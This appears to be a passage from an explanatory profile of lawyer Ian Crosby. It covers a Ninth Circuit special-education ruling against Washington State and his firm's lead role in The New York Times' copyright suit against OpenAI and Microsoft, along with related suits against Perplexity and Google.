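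But its community colleges did teach 21-year-olds, in classes where adults could earn a high school diploma or prepare for an equivalent exam. The students said this was public education, so the exception did not apply. The state replied that the classes were not free, because they cost $25 a quarter.

The students made two arguments in response. The first was that the exception mentions only "public education", without the word "free". Judge Miller (2024), in *N.D. v. Reykdal*, found some merit in this but could not accept it, because an earlier Ninth Circuit decision about Hawaii had read "free" into the exception. The second argument, which won the appeal, was that the state often waived the fee. In 2021–22 it did so for 24,332 students, about 40 percent of those enrolled, which made their classes free. Miller held that a state may stop offering free education at a certain age, but it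 cannot stop only for disabled students.

The trial judge, Lauren King, had also doubted that the students would suffer irreparable harm, which they had to show to get a preliminary injunction (an order that protects one side while a case continues). The Ninth Circuit pointed to a statement from E.A.'s mother that he showed signs of depression, began harming himself and lost communication skills when schools closed during the pandemic. The state objected that taking students back would be costly and impractical, but it had estimated that fewer than 20 would leave that year solely because of the age limit. The judges vacated King's decision and told her to enter an injunction.

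The Washington Autism Alliance's *Cedar Law Wins Impactful Ninth Circuit Decision on IDEA to Age 22* (2024) says that Crosby and Alex Hagel of Cedar Law both presented the argument. The court lists both men as counsel but only Crosby as having argued.

After the ruling, the state schools agency, OSPI (2024), issued guidance to districts on serving students until they turn 22. King granted the injunction in July 2024, according to the Washington Autism Alliance's *N.D. v. Reykdal Settlement Update*. E.A. turned 22 that month and N.D. was already too old, so the injunction did little for either. They gained more from the later settlement, in which the state agreed to cover up to $60,000 of educational expenses for E.A. and up to $150,000 for N.D.

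The settlement also lets other students who had aged out since November 2020 seek the teaching they missed. Susman Godfrey's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) shows a slow start: by early January 2025, districts had reported on 87 students, of whom three had asked for a meeting about make-up teaching and 42 were still in school without a break. Districts had yet to report on about 250 more. King had also declared Washington's age limit unlawful unless the state substantially changes how it charges and waives tuition for its adult classes, so the state might be able to restore the limit by charging everyone tuition.

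Crosby took the appeal without charging the students, but federal law lets the winning side in such a case recover its legal fees from the state. Washington agreed to pay reasonable fees, including those for the appeal, and the students' lawyers asked for $448,478 in fees and costs for the whole case.

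## How Susman Godfrey came to lead The New York Times' suit

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan on December 27, 2023, nineteen days after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Zillow in *Stross*. Crosby was now representing a copyright owner. The Times alleged that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build the language models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It also alleged that these products draw away its readers by reproducing or closely summarizing its journalism, and that they attribute false information to it.

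The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) put the damages in the billions of dollars. By May 2025 the Times was suing over more than 10 million registered copyrights, according to the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025), which the parties on both sides filed together. At the normal statutory minimum of $750 a work, that comes to $7.5 billion, provided the Times wins on all of them and the court treats each one as a separate work. (Crosby lost the opposite argument for Zillow in *VHT*, but the Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind a court in New York.)

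### From failed talks to a lawsuit

By its own account, the Times objected when it discovered that OpenAI and Microsoft were using its articles, then spent months trying to negotiate an agreement with them. It had already agreed terms with Google, Meta and Apple for the use of its journalism in new digital products, and it wanted to be paid fair value here too, but the talks failed. This account comes from the Times's legal complaint, so it gives only one side, and it omits how far apart the two sides were on price. By January 2025, other publishers, including the Associated Press, News Corp and Vox Media, had agreed to share content with OpenAI, according to OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025).

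Steven Lieberman of Rothwell Figg, an intellectual property firm in Washington, D.C., says in Lawdragon's *Meet the Lawyers Suing ChatGPT Over the Use of Copyrighted Works* that the Times came to his firm after ChatGPT's launch, when it learned that OpenAI was using its articles in a commercial product. Rothwell Figg then worked with the Times on the strategy for the suit.

Lieberman's firm was an obvious choice because it had about 20 media clients, and he and his colleague Jennifer Maisel had been advising them on artificial intelligence for several years before most of them had reason to worry about it. Maisel had worked as a computer scientist before law school and had built language models. Lieberman had started as a First Amendment lawyer for media companies and moved into patent cases around 1990.

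He does not mention Susman Godfrey. There seems to be no public account of when the Times hired the firm, or why it chose the firm or Crosby. The complaint names both firms as the Times's lawyers, with Susman Godfrey first, so the firm was involved by December 2023. Susman Godfrey's page on Crosby lists two of the Times's in-house lawyers as references, including its chief legal officer, Diane Brayton, which suggests that the Times is a satisfied client.

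Two of Susman Godfrey's cases in 2023 might seem to explain how it came to lead the Times' suit. In April, Fox News agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion Voting Systems, a voting machine maker that Fox had falsely linked to fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The firm's home page, *Choose Exceptional*, still features the settlement. On November 21, Susman Godfrey partner Justin Nelson sued OpenAI and Microsoft on behalf of nonfiction authors. Law360's *Craig Smyser (New York, NY)*, a docket list for one of Nelson's colleagues, lists the filing date under the case's later name, *Alter v. OpenAI*.

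When the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, Susman Godfrey had already been suing both companies over the same technology for five weeks. The firm had also negotiated Novell's settlement with Microsoft nineteen years earlier. Any of this could have appealed to the Times, but no public evidence connects it to the decision to hire the firm, which the Times may have made well before November.

Other lawyers had sued OpenAI on behalf of authors before Susman Godfrey did. Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick sued in San Francisco in June 2023, and the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued in New York that September. In February 2024 the New York court made Susman Godfrey one of three firms jointly leading the authors' cases there.

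Crosby is licensed in Washington State. A lawyer who is not admitted to a court can ask its permission to appear in a single case, which is called appearing *pro hac vice* ("for this occasion"). Courts routinely grant permission, usually on condition that a lawyer admitted there is also on the case. Trial lawyers with a national practice, as Crosby has, commonly work far from home this way.

### The motions to dismiss

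Judge Sidney Stein's first big decision in the suit was whether to dismiss some of the claims before trial. He heard the argument on January 14, 2025, in a session of about two and a half hours that also covered two similar suits, one from the New York Daily News and its sister papers and one from the Center for Investigative Reporting. Crosby spoke for the Times. Courthouse News reports that he called the predicted consequences for publishers "dire" and said that 30 to 50 percent of online news traffic would be diverted from the original sources. OpenAI's lawyer, Joseph Gratz, replied that ChatGPT was not designed to copy articles wholesale and that the newspapers had to coax it into doing so.

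This is the only argument in the suit that can be credited to Crosby with confidence. He may well have made others, but the news organizations' firms told Stein that they divided oral arguments among themselves, so the lead lawyer did not necessarily argue each time.

On March 26, Stein refused to dismiss the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed copyright directly and that they were responsible for infringement by ChatGPT's users, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). He dismissed some other claims, including several under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright information such as an author's name.

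The dismissed claims included the Times's allegation that OpenAI had removed such information from articles during training. Stein let the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting keep the same claim because he found that their complaints plausibly described the removal. The Times then asked to add matching allegations to its own complaint, and neither defendant opposed the request. The episode was a small embarrassment for the Times's lawyers because one of their firms, Rothwell Figg, also represented the Daily News.

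Much of the remaining work was discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Maisel told Lawdragon that the lawyers had to negotiate new procedures for inspecting petabytes of training data and for testing the models. Microsoft's records of its products' answers totaled 15 petabytes. Lieberman counted five law firms and more than 50 lawyers on OpenAI's side alone. The news organizations requested documents and took depositions together, so it is hard to say what any one of their lawyers contributed.

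### Thirteen lawsuits before one judge

By early 2025, OpenAI faced similar suits in New York and California. Federal law allows a panel of judges to send related cases from several districts to a single judge for pretrial proceedings. This arrangement, called multidistrict litigation (MDL), spares the parties from producing the same documents and witnesses several times and prevents conflicting pretrial rulings. Cases transferred from other districts normally return there for trial.

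OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the cases to be centralized in a multidistrict litigation (MDL). Some plaintiffs objected, partly because the judges in New York and California were already coordinating informally. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation created the MDL anyway and sent the cases to Judge Stein in April 2025. It noted that an MDL judge can organize leadership among the lawyers to reflect differences between the claims. The Times stayed in the court it had chosen, but now shared a judge and a schedule with about a dozen other suits.

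In a case with so many parties, a judge usually appoints a few lawyers as lead counsel to make the main decisions for a whole group, which keeps every lawyer from filing separate motions and questioning the same witnesses. In the May 2025 statement, the plaintiffs proposed two groups, one for news organizations and one for book authors. The news organizations argued that their suits concerned training too, but focused more than the book authors' suits on the output of ChatGPT and Copilot. They cited OpenAI and Microsoft, which had earlier stressed how alike the news suits were when they wanted the court to combine three of them.

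The defendants accepted the two groups but complained that the news organizations, which proposed four firms and six lawyers, wanted too many firms in charge. Susman Godfrey and Rothwell Figg justified their places by saying that they had worked on the news cases longest and that the Times had filed first. Loevy & Loevy had the most clients. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) reports that Stein appointed all six lawyers on May 22.

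Judge Stein was much stricter with the authors. They had asked for four firms as joint leads, advised by a steering committee, but he told them to choose one lawyer, according to *Judge Stein issues case management order for MDL suits v. OpenAI* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. They proposed two, Nelson and Rachel Geman of Lieff Cabraser. The blog's *Judge Stein appoints Justin A. Nelson* (2025) reports that Stein chose only Nelson.

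| Lawyer | Firm | Role | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Crosby | Susman Godfrey | Lead | The New York Times |
| Davida Brook | Susman Godfrey | Co-lead and liaison | The New York Times |
| Steven Lieberman | Rothwell Figg | Lead | The New York Times, Daily News group |
| Jennifer Maisel | Rothwell Figg | Co-lead | The New York Times, Daily News group |
| Matthew Topic | Loevy & Loevy | Lead | Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet |
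| Lance Koonce | Klaris Law | Lead | Ziff Davis |
| Justin Nelson | Susman Godfrey | Interim lead class counsel | Book authors |

The news organizations chose Brook, a Susman Godfrey partner, as their liaison counsel, the lawyer who handles a group's communication with the court and the other parties in an MDL. The post is administrative, but it made her the first contact for Stein and the defendants. The joint statement calls her "co-lead counsel for the New York Times" and says she had appeared regularly before the court since the suit began.

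This probably explains a confusing news report. On the day of the appointments, Brush (2025) reported in *Susman Godfrey Partner To Lead News Orgs In OpenAI MDL* that the news organizations' leader would be a Susman Godfrey lawyer who had helped secure the Dominion settlement. Brush almost certainly meant Brook, although the role sounds like Crosby's. The joint statement lists Dominion among Brook's cases, and Crosby's page does not list it among his. Nelson also worked on Dominion, but he leads the authors.

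Crosby is the senior Susman Godfrey lawyer on a team that two firms run together. His firm calls him lead counsel for the Times, and he comes first on the list of news lawyers that the plaintiffs gave Stein. But Brook is co-lead for the Times, and Lieberman is the lead lawyer at its other firm, Rothwell Figg, which Lawdragon describes as "co-leading" the suit.

Even so, Susman Godfrey's position is unusually strong. Its lawyers alone lead the authors' side, and they share the lead on the news side. The firm also represented authors in a copyright suit against the AI company Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. The firm believes this is the largest recovery ever in a US copyright case. Crosby does not list that case among his own.

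### Waiting for a ruling on fair use

The Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The main question is whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use, the defense Crosby had raised for Zillow. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from articles without reproducing them. The news organizations say the companies copied the articles to make competing products. They filed their opposition to the fair use motions on October 23, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

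Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs (arguments from people and organizations that are not parties to a case) on the motions. The recording industry's trade association supported the copyright owners, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the AI companies. Both had also filed briefs in *VHT*. The News/Media Alliance, whose general counsel is another of Crosby's references, supported the publishers.

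OpenAI published excerpts from 20 of the briefs supporting it, including one from the US government, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". It did not quote the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither party. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, says the foundation thought training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Judge Stein took a similar view, each side could win part of the case. OpenAI says two orders in 2026 narrowed the claims against it.

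Stein had not ruled by mid-November 2026. On November 24, the Authors Guild announced that both sides had filed their last briefs in its own case and the court would schedule a hearing next (Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026)). If Stein finds that important facts are still in dispute, some or all of the claims could go to trial.

### Britannica, Penske and the advertising exchanges

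Since the Times sued, other companies with complaints against AI developers or Google have hired Crosby's firm. His page lists him as lead counsel in three of these suits. All three appear to be pending, because the page includes news from as late as November 2026 but no result for any of them.

Encyclopaedia Britannica is suing Perplexity for allegedly infringing the copyright in more than 100,000 of its articles. Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that writes answers to questions using material from the web. Brook filed the complaint in September 2025. That November, during a dispute over evidence in the Times's suit, OpenAI (2025) pointed out to the court that her Britannica complaint had praised OpenAI as "an example of a leading AI company". The remark has no bearing on whether OpenAI infringed the Times's copyright, but it shows that suing several competitors in one industry can be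 awkward.

The second suit is an antitrust case in which Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, accuses Google of exploiting its search monopoly. Publishers let Google index their pages so that readers can find them, and Penske says Google also uses those pages to write the AI summaries that appear with search results. Crosby's page calls this material "educational publisher content", an odd label for Penske's magazines. The phrase would fit Chegg, a homework-help company whose own suit against Google is among Brook's cases, so the firm may have reused an old description.

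In the third, the advertising exchanges Index Exchange, Kargo and TripleLift are seeking damages from Google in another MDL in Manhattan. An advertising exchange runs the automated auctions in which advertisers bid for space on websites, and Google owns a large one. The exchanges rely on an earlier case in which the US government proved that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this market, but they still have to prove how much money they lost as a result.
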